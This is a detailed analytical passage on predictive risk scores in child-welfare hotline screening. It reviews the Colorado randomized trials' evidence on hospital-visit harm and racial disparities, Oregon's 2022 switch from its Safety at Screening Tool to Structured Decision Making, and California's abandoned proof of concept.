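The department plans to train new screeners better and to give staff individual feedback on overrides that may have improved or worsened decisions. Before the AFST, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners did not learn what happened to a family after they made a recommendation, except in rare cases when a child died. Feedback limited to deaths would teach staff to fear closing a referral, because they would never hear about the families they had been right to leave alone, so the new feedback will need to include those families too. The statistical studies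 cover decisions only up to March 2021, so they cannot show whether the county has carried out these plans.

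## What the Colorado trials found when teams could ignore the score

Allegheny introduced its score across the whole county, so researchers there had to compare decisions before and after the launch. Douglas and Larimer counties each ran a randomized trial in which RED Teams saw scores for some families but not others. Teams could ignore the scores they saw.

### The Cornell trial in Douglas County

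Douglas had reason to think its teams could use help. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored the county's old referrals, they found that staff had often screened in the lowest-scoring referrals and screened out the highest-scoring ones. Among children who had come to the agency because of a death or near-death and who had earlier referrals, 30 percent had scored a 20 on an earlier referral.

The developers' tests also gave staff a reason to be careful with the score. In data from the Denver area, children who scored 17 or more were 3.9 times as likely as lower-scoring children to have a fatal or near-fatal incident later. Among Black children the ratio was only 1.4, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.51 to 3.87, so the score may have been a poor predictor of this kind of harm for them. There were too few cases to establish a difference between racial groups, but the researchers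 still recommended telling call screeners about the possible difference.

Maria Fitzpatrick and Christopher Wildeman of Cornell University evaluated the tool with a randomized trial because old records could not show how teams would react to a score. Each morning, an administrator used an online randomizer to choose which RED Teams would see scores that day, while the other teams worked as usual. The researchers planned to record each team's decisions and the start and end times of its meetings.

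Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Wildeman reported their results in 2022. Grimon and Mills, who ran the Larimer trial, summarize them as slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but they give no figures and don't say whether investigations rose or fell. The shorter discussions are puzzling because Douglas teams were supposed to see the score only after reaching a decision. Teams may have spent less time on a family's history because they knew a score was coming, or some may have looked at it early.

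The trial could not establish whether the scores made children better off. Each new referral went to whichever team was available, so a family referred more than once could have a score for one referral and none for the next. If half the teams saw scores on a given day, a family with three referrals had an 88 percent chance of getting a score at least once. Families with many referrals, who may also have had the most serious problems, were therefore the most likely to get one. The researchers could compare decisions made on the same day, but they could not cleanly compare what happened to the children over the following year.

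The COVID-19 pandemic added to the difficulty about a year after the trial began. Schools had made nearly a quarter of the county's referrals. Any fall in referrals would have left fewer children to compare, and studying rare outcomes such as removals requires large samples.

### How the Larimer trial assigned scores

Grimon and Mills avoided the first problem by randomizing households. Each household entered the intervention or control group the first time it came before a team and stayed there for the rest of the trial. Because children often move between homes, the researchers tied the assignment to the mother. Teams looked up every referral in the same way, but the tool showed them the scores for intervention households and hid the scores for control households.

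About 170 workers took part in the meetings during the 17-month trial. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals and follows each child from the first referral a team discussed. Teams looked at most of the scores available to them, but the researchers compared everyone in the intervention group with everyone in the control group, including families whose teams never looked at the score. The results therefore measure the effect of offering teams a score, which is what an agency would do if it made the tool voluntary.

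The randomization had some problems. The Centre for Social Data Analytics, which developed the tool, made a coding error, so some children's chance of getting a score depended on how many siblings they had. Grimon and Mills corrected for this by comparing children with the same number of siblings. They also dropped 238 children whose original assignment the system had overwritten, and another 243 from families with several referrals before their first team meeting, because some of these children had received conflicting assignments. In 80 cases, a team gained access to a control child's score because of changes in the family.

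With these and other exclusions, the analysis leaves out about a third of the 6,852 children who received their first score during the trial. Most of the children excluded for other reasons had a sibling already in the trial, or their referral never went to an ordinary team. The remaining children in the two groups were similar on the characteristics the researchers could check, including earlier hospital visits. This is reassuring, although it can't rule out differences that nobody recorded.

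The tool's developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had more influence over how the trial ran than over how it measured success. The trial is part of a research program they lead, and their colleagues supplied both the scores and the group assignments. But the main outcomes came from the state hospital association, whose records the developers did not have. A Princeton University research center funded the project, and Grimon and Mills registered the trial in advance.

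### Fewer hospital visits without more investigations

To measure harm independently of the agency's own decisions, Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that earlier research had linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the first referral because an investigation may itself send a child to a doctor. The table gives the average number of visits per child in the control group and the estimated change when teams could see a score.

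| Type of hospital visit | Control average per child | Change with the score available | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admission | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Diagnosis of maltreatment | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

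A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. None of the six results has a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard, but all six point towards less harm. The 21 percent fall in injury admissions, which Grimon and Mills highlight in their abstract, amounts to about 34 fewer admissions per 1,000 children.

The researchers also combined the six measures into a harm index. They put the measures on a common scale, so that rare visits counted as much as common ones, and averaged them. The index fell by 0.05 standard deviations in the intervention group (p = 0.046). Children who entered foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, a gap about nine times the average effect.

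The index result barely meets the usual standard for statistical significance, and it depends partly on how the researchers combined the measures. They had registered the six outcomes in advance but not the formula for the index. Several other formulas gave similar results. The weakest result, a 13 percent drop with a p-value of 0.100, came from counting every hospital visit that fell into at least one of the six categories. Grimon and Mills prefer their index because that count mostly reflects high-priority admissions, the most common category. Their reasoning is sensible, but fixing the formula before anyone saw the data would have been more convincing.

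The strongest statistical result is for the children with the most harm. About 1.5 percent of the control group were in the top 1 percent of the index for the whole sample, and access to the score reduced that share by 60 percent (p = 0.004), or about 20 fewer children. Most of the children with a hospital diagnosis of maltreatment were in this top group. The researchers had not registered this analysis in advance either, so it needs confirmation from another trial. They still use the 20 children to estimate that the tool saved about $1.25 million in public costs. Building and running it for two years cost about $280,000.

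Two further checks suggest that the effect was real. For 11 percent of the children in the intervention group, the team tried to see the score but the tool was temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the control group. Total hospital visits also did not change significantly, so the results don't seem to come from families avoiding hospitals.

The agency's own records provide weaker evidence of a benefit. New referrals fell by a statistically insignificant 5 percent, and the trial was too small to detect even a 15 percent change in removals. Giving Larimer's teams a score probably reduced harm to children, but the size of the reduction is uncertain. Having the score did not lead the teams to investigate more families.

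### How teams may have chosen better

The share of children investigated hardly varied with the score in the control group, and access to the score changed this very little. This rules out the obvious explanation, that teams with the tool investigated more high-scoring children and fewer low-scoring ones. An earlier draft of the paper reported that teams with the tool had become slightly less likely to investigate high-scoring children. That result disappeared when the researchers removed 544 children whose referrals went to overflow meetings where nobody used the tool.

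The law limits what the agency may investigate, but teams also have other good reasons not to visit every family with a high score. Many of these families already have an open case, and the agency had investigated, within the previous year, 30 percent of the children with the highest score, so another visit might have added little. Grimon and Mills think teams considered how much a visit would help as well as how much danger the child was in, whereas the model predicts only the risk of removal.

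If so, teams with the score should have chosen more vulnerable children for investigation in ways that the score itself did not capture. The researchers tested this in four ways:

- **Later harm among closed referrals.** Children whom teams screened out had a harm index 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available. The agency did not investigate these children, so the difference suggests that teams had become better at recognizing who was safe. The result is significant only at the 10 percent level.
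- **Injuries found by investigators.** Investigators found an injury on about 6 percent of the children they visited in the control group. The rate was 5 points higher in the intervention group.
- **Earlier hospital visits.** Among children with scores of 16 to 20, control teams had tended to investigate those with less hospital-recorded harm in the previous six months. With the score available, this tendency disappeared, although teams could not see hospital records directly.
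- **Predicted harm.** The researchers predicted each child's future harm from information available before the decision. Teams with the score were somewhat more likely to investigate the children with higher predictions.

The injury finding is particularly useful because it comes from a separate source. Investigators did not have access to the tool, so the score probably did not prompt them to look harder for bruises. Together, the tests make better selection a plausible explanation, but only if investigations help children a great deal.

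Teams screened out about 70 percent of the children. If the children whom intervention teams screened out were 0.06 standard deviations safer than those whom control teams screened out, a rough calculation implies that the children investigated in the intervention group started out about 0.14 standard deviations worse off than those investigated in the control group. They ended up slightly better off, so investigations in the intervention group would have had to reduce harm by about 0.17 standard deviations more, on average, than those in the control group. That is possible if an investigation leads to effective help, but the trial did not measure the effect of investigations directly.

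Another of the researchers' tests provides little independent evidence that better selection reduced harm. They drew 1,000 random groups of children and found that an improvement of 1 standard deviation among the screened-out children went with an improvement of 0.72 in the group overall. But those children make up about 70 percent of the sample, so any random difference among them would change the overall average by roughly 70 percent as much.

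With the score available, notes of the teams' discussions were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score gave teams a quick summary of the family's history and left them more time to consider what had changed since then. For instance, a team that sees a score of 17 might ask whether the parent who caused the earlier referrals still lives in the home.

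The reduction in harm was also concentrated among complicated referrals, where the notes expressed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been to hospital for one of the reasons in the index. In the remaining referrals, the estimated effect was close to zero. This pattern fits the idea that a score helps most when a team is unsure. However, the researchers can't tell whether the score itself helped or whether any reminder to think about the family's history would have had the same effect.

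### The evidence on racial and other disparities

In the control group, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar scores. Among children with below-median scores, the gap was about 60 percentage points. When teams could see the score, they investigated low-scoring Black children at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. A low score may have led workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

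The sample included only 170 Black children. After the researchers divided them by group and by high or low score, the smallest of the four cells could have contained as few as 23. A few decisions can change a percentage substantially in a group that small, so the 60-point gap is not a precise estimate. The gap narrowed under every definition of race the researchers tried, but by different amounts. Douglas County's developers had also found signs that the score predicted severe harm less accurately for Black children, so a low score is not an equally good reason to leave every child alone.

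Grimon and Mills also estimate that access to the score narrowed gaps in the harm index by 50 to 80 percent for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. They have withdrawn a highly significant joint result reported in an earlier version of the paper because a software command had handled the comparison incorrectly. The trial gives no sign that a voluntary score made disparities worse, but it is much weaker evidence that the score reduced them.

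### If the algorithm had decided alone

The trial could not include a group in which the algorithm made the decision, because state law determines some decisions regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills instead calculated what might have happened to the control group under a hypothetical rule of investigating the 30 percent of children with the highest predicted risk, the same share that staff investigated.

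When staff and the rule agree about a child, the researchers use the actual outcome. When staff investigated but the rule would not have, the researchers assume that closing the referral would have left the child no worse off. This assumption favors the algorithm because it rules out any harm to children from not investigating.

The hardest cases are the children whom staff screened out but the rule would have investigated. Nobody knows how much an investigation would have helped them, so the researchers subtract an assumed benefit, R, from each child's actual harm index, y:

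harm under the rule = max(y − R, H)

H is the lowest possible value of the index, the value for a child with none of the six kinds of hospital visit. If R is 0.5, a child whose index was 2.0 would have ended up at 1.5, but a child at the minimum would not have improved. The researchers repeat the calculation for many values of R.

When the assumed benefit, R, was below 1 standard deviation, staff with access to the score did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. At larger values, the two were about equal. The smaller values are more realistic, because a benefit of 1 standard deviation would be about twice the gap in harm between children who entered foster care and those who did not. The abstract's claim that people and the algorithm together would outperform automation is therefore stronger than the evidence on harm supports. The evidence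 better supports the conclusion that, even under generous assumptions, the algorithm alone did no better than staff who could consult it.

Those assumptions may also be less generous than they look. The calculation leaves out the possibility that some investigations harmed children, who would have been better off under a rule that skipped those investigations. It also assigns every investigation the same benefit, although the benefit surely varies between families.

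Grimon and Mills tested a second hypothetical rule, which would investigate the 30 percent of children who later suffered the most harm. No real model could follow this rule, because it requires knowing the future. Even so, an investigation would have to reduce a child's index by more than half a standard deviation for the rule to do better than staff who had the score.

The calculation is more reliable for estimating which children would have been investigated under the algorithm alone, because that needs no assumption about the benefits of a visit. Following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without it. Gaps by race, ethnicity, sex and income were all smallest when staff decided with the score available, though some estimates are imprecise. In Allegheny, Stapleton and colleagues also found that following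 the score alone would have produced a wider racial gap than staff decisions did.

### If a high score had required an investigation

The second counterfactual is closer to a policy an agency might adopt. Grimon and Mills considered whether Larimer should have made investigation mandatory above a high score, and they cite Pittsburgh as having such a protocol. They looked at the children whom teams had screened out and examined how much harm those with the highest scores later experienced.

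When teams could not see the score, they closed some referrals that they probably should have investigated. Screened-out children with a score of 20 later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above the control average. When teams could see the score, that gap was 0.1 standard deviations. The estimated reduction is 0.46 standard deviations (p = 0.070).

A mandate might therefore have helped the control teams, but it would have caught much less among teams that already saw the score. Those teams seem to have been better at working out which 20s needed a visit, though they did not investigate a larger share of them. Requiring visits to the rest would have taken investigators' time and intruded on families for little apparent benefit.

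This is the trial's most direct evidence for leaving staff free to disagree with a score, but the estimate concerns a single score and its p-value is above the usual cutoff. Average harm can also hide children who badly needed help, and hospital records miss neglect that never leads to a hospital visit.

The researchers also did not test Allegheny's actual policy, which lets a supervisor close a high-scoring referral. Larimer made its decisions in teams, and a single screener with a supervisor might not be as good at picking out the right referrals among those that scored 20. The reduction in harm did not clearly differ between larger and smaller teams, but the trial had no individual decision makers to compare them with.

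### A county where only morning teams saw the score

Haim and Vaithianathan studied the unnamed western county that began showing scores to its teams in December 2021, not Larimer. Teams that met in the morning could see the score and those that met in the afternoon could not, because of a technical constraint in the county's case management system rather than random assignment. The data cover about 130,000 child-referrals from October 2020 to September 2023.

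Using the score was voluntary, as it was in Larimer. Facilitators could open a screen that showed a number from 1 to 20, a color from green to red and a label from "very low" to "very high". The county told them to treat the score as one more piece of information and otherwise run the discussion as before.

Haim and Vaithianathan conclude that access to the score made teams less likely to investigate low-risk referrals. When teams did investigate these families, they more often chose a less formal assessment, which does not require a finding about whether abuse took place. The researchers report no increase in investigations of higher-risk referrals and no change in the total number of investigations. The effects faded over time, even though teams used the tool more often. The researchers suggest that workers may have learned what they could from the score or stopped paying attention to it.

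The Douglas and Larimer results partly agree. In both counties, giving teams a score they could ignore left the total number of investigations about the same and did not lead teams to investigate every high scorer. But Larimer's teams did not clearly reduce investigations of low scorers, and Haim and Vaithianathan did not have hospital records to check whether children were safer.

Their study also has serious internal problems. The method they describe, difference-in-differences, requires knowing how morning and afternoon teams differed before the launch. But the researchers acknowledge that unreliable timestamps kept them from telling morning and afternoon meetings apart in that period, and they call such a design impossible in their discussion of limitations. After the launch, morning teams investigated 48 percent of children and afternoon teams 37 percent, but the teams received different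 kinds of referral, so the score may not explain any difference between them.

The results also depend on the comparison. When the researchers compared referrals by whether the team had used the score, investigations fell mainly for low-risk and medium-risk referrals. When they compared them by whether the score was available, investigations of high-risk referrals rose relative to very low-risk ones, which conflicts with their conclusion that the tool had no effect at higher risk. The figures for new referrals within two years are also inconsistent. One table links use of the tool to a 3-point fall, and another links it to a rise from 51 to 56 percent.

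Removals within 75 days were more common among children whose teams had used the score, at 0.36 percent compared with 0.13 percent. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that these teams may have focused more on the most serious cases. Teams could also have consulted the score when a case already looked serious, which would produce the same pattern. Given these problems, the study can't establish how much the score changed decisions or whether the changes helped.

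A smaller part of the study compared referrals just above and just below the boundaries between risk labels, where the predicted risk was almost the same but the color changed. Most boundaries made no difference. But when the label changed from "high" to "very high" and the color from orange to red, teams were more likely to investigate and to choose the formal track. The county had never specified what a team should do at each color, but some workers may still have read red as a recommendation, so a display can put mild pressure on staff even without a rule.

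Haim and Vaithianathan think agencies might need stronger measures to keep a voluntary tool from losing its influence. They suggest that staff investigate every referral with a high or very high score by default, unless the team overrides this and gives its reasons. This would resemble Allegheny's high-risk protocol. They argue partly that the score predicted removal better than staff decisions did. But staff were deciding whether a new allegation justified a visit, and the score didn't take that allegation into account.

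The Larimer trial suggests that such a rule would add little where teams already discuss the score carefully. Its evidence deserves more weight because it randomized families and measured harm through hospital records, but neither study tested the rule. An agency could do so by randomly assigning some high-scoring referrals to a default and others to an advisory score, then comparing what happened to the children.

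## Why Oregon dropped its tool in 2022

In May 2022, two months after the Larimer trial ended, Oregon told its hotline staff that they would soon stop using risk scores. The Associated Press had reported a few weeks earlier on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool, but Oregon had been working on a different screening process since 2020, so the story could not have prompted that work. It is less clear why the state gave up the score altogether instead of keeping it alongside the new process.

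### From 11 screeners to the whole state

Oregon built the Safety at Screening Tool when its staff were investigating more families. Oregon DHS reported that screeners sent about 29,000 of 67,466 reports (43 percent) for investigation in 2012 and about 44,000 of 85,974 (51 percent) in 2018. Within two years, 13 percent of the investigated reports and 8 percent of the reports that screeners closed had led to a child's removal. The agency concluded that, with help, screeners could better choose which reports to investigate.

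The pilot began in December 2018 with 11 screeners, who worked at the new Oregon Child Abuse Hotline or in a district covering Marion, Polk and Yamhill counties. The state was also moving all screening from local offices to the hotline in Portland. It set April 8, 2019 as the date for centralized screening, according to a rule filing by the Oregon Department of Human Services (2019). Trainers then taught the tool to the hotline's staff in groups of 20 to 30, and most of the staff were using it by July.

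The score therefore went into use statewide just as the workplace, most of the staff and the procedures were changing. Oregon DHS acknowledged at the time that the effect of any one change might be hard to identify.

### What the agency, the senator and the press said

On May 19, 2022, the agency's deputy director, Lacey Andresen, emailed staff that hotline workers would stop using the algorithm at the end of June. Ho and Burke (2022) reported in *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* that the decision followed "extensive analysis" and that its stated purpose was to reduce disparities concerning which families the state investigates. The agency's spokesman, Jake Sunderland, would not elaborate on those disparities.

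Sunderland gave a fuller explanation in Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use of Child Abuse Risk Algorithm* (2022). He said the agency had chosen in 2021 to replace its screening process to improve equity, accuracy and consistency. The new process, Structured Decision Making, could not include the score. He denied that the press coverage had influenced the decision or that the agency was dropping the tool because its results were biased. He said the developers had corrected the scores for unequal error rates between racial groups.

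Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, attributed the decision to drop the tool to the concerns he had raised about racial bias. He told Ho and Burke that he had long worried about the state's child welfare algorithms, and he had contacted the department again after the story about Allegheny. He was also a chief sponsor of a bill to oversee automated decision systems, so the decision helped his case for the bill.

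Both news reports mentioned the research on Allegheny alongside Oregon's decision, but neither gave evidence that the research led to it. The research did not cover Oregon's tool, which used fewer kinds of records than Allegheny's and included a correction for race.

Andresen's email and Sunderland's denial are compatible. An agency can expect a new process to produce fairer decisions without having found its old score biased, because screeners' decisions can also create disparities. But the agency does not appear to have published the "extensive analysis", so outsiders cannot check whether the problem lay with the score, the screeners or both.

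### What the dates can settle

Oregon developed the new process with Evident Change, the organization behind Structured Decision Making. Their partnership began in 2020, according to the Oregon Child Abuse Hotline's 2024 annual report. In an undated newsletter, the hotline's manager, Kristen Khamnohack, explained that screening needed to be as transparent and equitable as possible. She added that 12 states had adopted or were preparing to adopt a similar screening form in the previous five years. She did not mention the risk score in her explanation.

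By November 2021, the Oregon Department of Human Services had a detailed draft of the form in its *SDM Screening and Response Priority Assessment Policy and Procedures* (2021), with no place for a risk score. The draft predates the Associated Press story by five months, which is good evidence for Sunderland's claim that the change of process came first.

However, adopting the form and abandoning the score were separate decisions. Sunderland told Ho and Burke that officials had long been considering a new process but had decided only "recently" that it would completely replace the algorithm. They could have made that second decision before or after the story appeared, and Wyden had raised concerns before it did. Questions from a senator and reporters gave the agency another reason to give up a score it no longer needed, though nobody has produced a document showing that this affected the outcome.

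The best-supported explanation is that Oregon dropped the tool because its new process made the score unnecessary. Outside pressure may have led the state to drop the tool or announce the decision sooner, but the order of events doesn't prove that.

Oregon was also having practical trouble with its other predictive projects. It had paused a pilot algorithm for deciding when foster children could return home because the data were inadequate. It had considered three more models, including one to predict a child's risk of death or severe injury, but never built them. The agency was also about to hire its eighth child welfare director in six years, and such turnover can leave a project without supporters. These circumstances make it plausible, but don't prove, that the agency lost interest in its screening tool.

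Wyden called the algorithms "untested," which was partly right. Oregon had tested its scores against old reports, but apparently never published a test of how the scores affected screeners' decisions. He also said the state was "pausing" the screening tool, but the state had announced a permanent replacement.

Sunderland gave June 30 as the date for the new process, but it began in August 2022, according to the hotline's annual reports. If the agency dropped the scores on schedule, screeners worked for at least a month with neither the scores nor the new process. The agency may instead have kept the scores a little longer.

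### How Structured Decision Making reaches a recommendation

Oregon's Structured Decision Making screening form is a checklist of allegations, and a single tick is enough for a recommendation to investigate. Some other Structured Decision Making forms add up points for risk factors instead.

The February 2024 manual, the Oregon Department of Human Services' *SDM Screening and Response Time Assessment* (2024), assigns the form to the screener who took the report. The screener first gathers information from the caller and reviews the family's relevant history, then works through four steps:

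1. **Select the allegations.** The screener ticks every item that matches a written definition. The items fall under neglect, physical abuse, sexual abuse or exploitation, mental injury and threat of harm.
2. **Read off the recommendation.** If there is at least one tick, the form recommends assigning the report for investigation. If there are none, it recommends closing it.
3. **Check for an override.** The screener looks through a short list of circumstances that reverse the recommendation.
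4. **Set the response time.** For an assigned report, a series of questions leads to a deadline of 24 hours, 72 hours or 10 business days.

Under the definitions, the screener considers what is happening to this child now. A caller's report that there is no food in the house does not alone amount to neglect. The screener also has to consider how often this happens, how long it lasts and whether the child eats at school or with relatives. For an allegation of poor supervision, the screener considers the age and abilities of the child and of whoever was left in charge. For a physical injury, relevant facts include its severity, its location on the body and whether the explanation fits.

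The response-time questions are similarly specific. A child needs a visit within 24 hours if they have a current injury from alleged abuse or if their family may flee. A child who discloses past abuse by a parent they no longer have contact with can usually wait up to 10 business days.

The screener can override a recommendation to investigate in only four situations: the alleged abuse happened in the past and the alleged perpetrator has since died of unrelated causes; the child is not an Oregon child; the alleged perpetrator is a child living in another jurisdiction; or the alleged abuse took place in another country and the alleged perpetrator is there. A report with no boxes ticked still goes to an investigator if a tribe, the police or the state office that investigates abuse in licensed care requests it. The screener can also delete a report that contains neither an allegation nor any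 sign of risk to a child.

There is no box for a screener who thinks a visit would achieve nothing, or who has a bad feeling about a call that fits none of the definitions. The manual does not give supervisors a general power to override either, though the separate procedure manual it refers to for details may add requirements. Under the Oregon Administrative Rules in force in March 2024, a screener must have every closed report reviewed and must get a supervisor's approval before deciding not to document information.

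### Why a risk score did not fit the form

Sunderland told Willamette Week that Structured Decision Making uses "family specific information", while the risk score relied on aggregate child welfare data. But the score also drew on each family's own records.

The new form also uses family history. Its definition of threatened neglect, for example, covers a parent with a recent confirmed finding of neglect whose children still live elsewhere because the problem has not improved. The 2021 draft would have gone further by requiring an investigation when a household with a child under five was about to have its fourth consecutive report closed. The 2024 manual does not include that rule among its overrides, although other state rules also govern screening.

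A better explanation for the conflict is that the form and the score measure different things. Staff use the form to determine whether the caller has described something that Oregon law defines as abuse, whereas the score forecast what might happen to the child over the next two years. A child could therefore score 4 because of past reports even if the new call alleged nothing that met a legal definition of abuse, or score 1 even if a first-time caller described a serious assault.

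Oregon would have had to add an override based on a prediction to let the score change either result. That would have undermined one of the form's main purposes, which was to help investigators and other child welfare workers understand why the hotline had assigned a report. They can check a ticked item against its definition and dispute it, but they could not have traced a score of 3 back through more than 180 variables.

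Still, Sunderland's statement that the score "could not be incorporated" described a design choice more than a technical barrier. Oregon could have kept the score off the form and used it to select closed reports for further review, much as Douglas County planned. The agency has not said publicly whether it considered this. It would have had to maintain a model and train staff for a smaller benefit, which may be why it did not use the score this way.

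### What happened to screeners' discretion

The form leaves Oregon's screeners less freedom than the score did.

| | Safety at Screening Tool | Structured Decision Making, February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How likely is removal or a later investigation within two years? | Does the report describe abuse as Oregon defines it? |
| Main basis | Administrative records and details of the report | The allegation, with relevant family history |
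| Result | Two scores from 1 to 4 for each child | A recommendation to assign or close |
| Effect on the decision | No preset decision in the published accounts | The recommendation stands unless a listed override applies |
| Main room for judgment | How much weight to give the scores | Whether the facts fit a definition |

In the earlier invented example, a neighbor complained that two brothers ride their bicycles after dark. Under the old tool, the screener would have seen a removal score of 4 and could have sent an investigator because of the family's long record. With the new form, the screener would probably find that the complaint does not meet the definition of poor supervision. The form would then recommend closing the report, and the record alone would not change that.

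The 13-year-old whose father locks him out overnight would get the opposite result. One definition covers a parent who refuses a child entry without providing a safe alternative. If the boy had nowhere safe to go, the screener would tick that definition and assign the report. His family's short record, which might have produced a low score, would no longer be a reason to let the report wait.

The new process gives a more sensible result in both examples because the decision depends on the allegation. It is weaker when the danger comes from a pattern of minor calls, none of which meets a definition. A predictive score can draw attention to such a pattern, but screeners using the form have to notice it themselves. In its 2023 quality reviews, the Oregon Child Abuse Hotline rated the documented review of family history as fully sufficient in only 70 percent of reports.

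Oregon law already limited screeners' discretion before 2022 by defining abuse, so the form may have reduced that discretion less than the table suggests. Judging by the hotline's figures, supervisors were also reviewing closed reports while screeners used the score. But in the last quarter of 2021, the hotline completed and approved only 54 percent of closures within ten days. Two years later the share was 94 percent, so supervisors could correct mistakes sooner.

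Most of the remaining discretion is in how screeners interpret definitions, such as what counts as a "real and plausible threat." In testimony to the Oregon legislature, the Bipartisan Policy Center identified neglect and threatened harm as the hardest kinds of maltreatment to define. Together they account for more than 80 percent of maltreatment incidents in the state. Screeners therefore have to use the most judgment on the most common kinds of report, even though the form turns their answers into a fixed recommendation.

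### The evidence on screening before and after the change

There appears to be no published evaluation of how the Safety at Screening Tool performed in use. In 2019, Oregon DHS predicted that by December of that year, more investigations would find abuse or unsafe children, fewer closed reports would lead to a later investigation or removal, and racial disparities in placements would shrink. No public report seems to record whether any of this happened.

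Two outside reviews do not supply the missing evidence. The Oregon Secretary of State's *Oregon Can More Effectively Use Family Services to Limit Foster Care* (2020) audited services for families and counted 89,451 abuse reports in 2019. Public Knowledge's *Assessment Findings Report* (2023) reviewed the child welfare system as a whole. It listed the redesigned screening process and the central hotline among the state's improvements in child safety, according to KTVZ's *Oregon Child Welfare reports 2023 prevention, safety improvements, declining foster care rolls*. But centralization began years before Structured Decision Making, so this praise does not show that the form made children safer than the score had.

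Since the change, staff have investigated a slightly smaller share of reports. The monthly rate in 2023 ranged from 47 to 50 percent, and the Oregon Child Abuse Hotline thought the lower rate corresponded to the new form's introduction. In 2024, staff assigned 46,483 of 96,216 reports for investigation, or 48 percent, compared with 51 percent in 2018. That was still more investigations than in 2018, because the number of reports had grown. The 2018 figure comes almost entirely from before the pilot, so comparing it with 2024 does not show what effect the score had.

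To test whether staff apply the form consistently, the hotline had everyone who made screening decisions, including supervisors and trainers, use it on written vignettes in April and October 2023. They chose correctly between assigning and closing 85 percent of the time in April and 81 percent in October. They identified allegations of sexual abuse every time, but recognized threat of harm only 67 percent of the time and mental injury only 40 percent. This suggests that workers still disagree about the vaguer categories even with a detailed checklist.

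Quality reviews of real reports gave a better result in 2024, when reviewers agreed with the decision to assign or close in 96 percent of the reports they checked, according to the Oregon Child Abuse Hotline. The vignettes may have been harder than ordinary calls. Reviewers of real reports also depend on what the screener wrote down, and they found the documentation sufficient only 69 percent of the time. Both exercises measure whether staff followed the rules, not whether the children whose reports they closed were safe.

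There is even less evidence on racial equity, although the agency gave equity as a reason for the change. The hotline expects more consistent decisions to reduce racial disparities, but its 2023 and 2024 reports do not compare investigation rates by race. Their equity measures concern information gathering, such as whether screeners asked about Native heritage or a family's culture. In 2024, screeners gathered enough cultural information in 43 percent of the calls reviewed, below the hotline's 80 percent benchmark. Consistency would not guarantee equity, because staff can uniformly apply a definition that covers some communities' hardships more readily than others'.

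Oregon has continued to revise the form. In spring 2024, six workgroups, which included tribal staff, doctors, school representatives and people with personal experience of the system, began proposing changes. The hotline expected to introduce a new version in early 2026, but its release is unconfirmed. The legislature also ordered a study, due in September 2025, of the scope of child abuse investigations. Any change to the legal definitions would alter which reports the form sends to an investigator, even if screeners used it as before.

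## Why other agencies never deployed such tools, and what recent adopters chose

Oregon dropped a score that its hotline staff had used for more than three years. California studied a similar model and dropped it before any county worker had used it. Illinois used a risk-alert system but ended the contract after the alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Los Angeles County also abandoned an early tool, then in 2021 adopted a model that is not used to decide whether to investigate a new report.

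### California's proof of concept

In 2016 Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who had built Allegheny's tool, began to study whether a similar tool would work in California. The state had no system that joined child welfare records to those of other agencies, so they wanted to know whether a model built from child protection records alone could come close to the Allegheny tool's accuracy. According to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*, the project ran until June 2018. Its partners included the California Department of Social Services and the child welfare departments of Los Angeles, Monterey and San Francisco counties.

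The researchers compared the model with a Structured Decision Making risk assessment that California had used since 1998. The model was better at identifying children who would later have chronic or intensive involvement with the child protection system, but the comparison could not show whether staff who saw a score would make better decisions. "There is nothing being piloted," Putnam-Hornstein said in a talk that Government Technology covered.

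The tests may also have overstated the model's accuracy. When much of the same team later built a model for Los Angeles, they compared it with the statewide version only after removing several "likely forward-looking" predictors, according to *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* by Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues. Those predictors probably contained information that staff would not have had when the call came in, so a model tested with them would look more accurate than it could be in use.

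The outcome the model predicted also mattered. According to Government Technology, the California model was meant to estimate how likely a child was to be reported more than once over two years. Allegheny dropped its own re-referral score partly because it tended to rate Black children higher, so people concerned about racial equity had good reason to worry about a model that predicted repeat reports. The California researchers also tested other outcomes, including foster care, and the state could have asked for a model that predicted one of those instead.

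### The state's objections

The Department of Social Services set out some of its objections in a 2019 memo about the project's ethics review, which the academics Brett Drake and Melissa Jonson-Reid had written the year before. The National Coalition for Child Protection Reform (NCCPR), an advocacy group that opposes these tools, published extracts from the memo in a 2022 blog post, *In child welfare, where do ethics reviews come from?*

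According to NCCPR, the reviewers thought it acceptable to use race as a predictor because it would make the model more accurate. The department disagreed. It accepted that leaving race out would not eliminate bias, since many other variables are correlated with race, but wrote that adding race "simply provides an opportunity for more bias" to enter the predictions.

The reviewers had also defended scoring every child at birth, which California had never proposed. The department called that unethical and had no intention of doing it. It thought picking out families with no involvement in child welfare would violate their privacy and their right to raise their children as they saw fit.

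The department could have held both objections and still adopted a hotline model like Allegheny's, which leaves out race and scores only families whom somebody has reported. The extracts therefore reveal more about what the department thought of the ethics review than about why it dropped the project.

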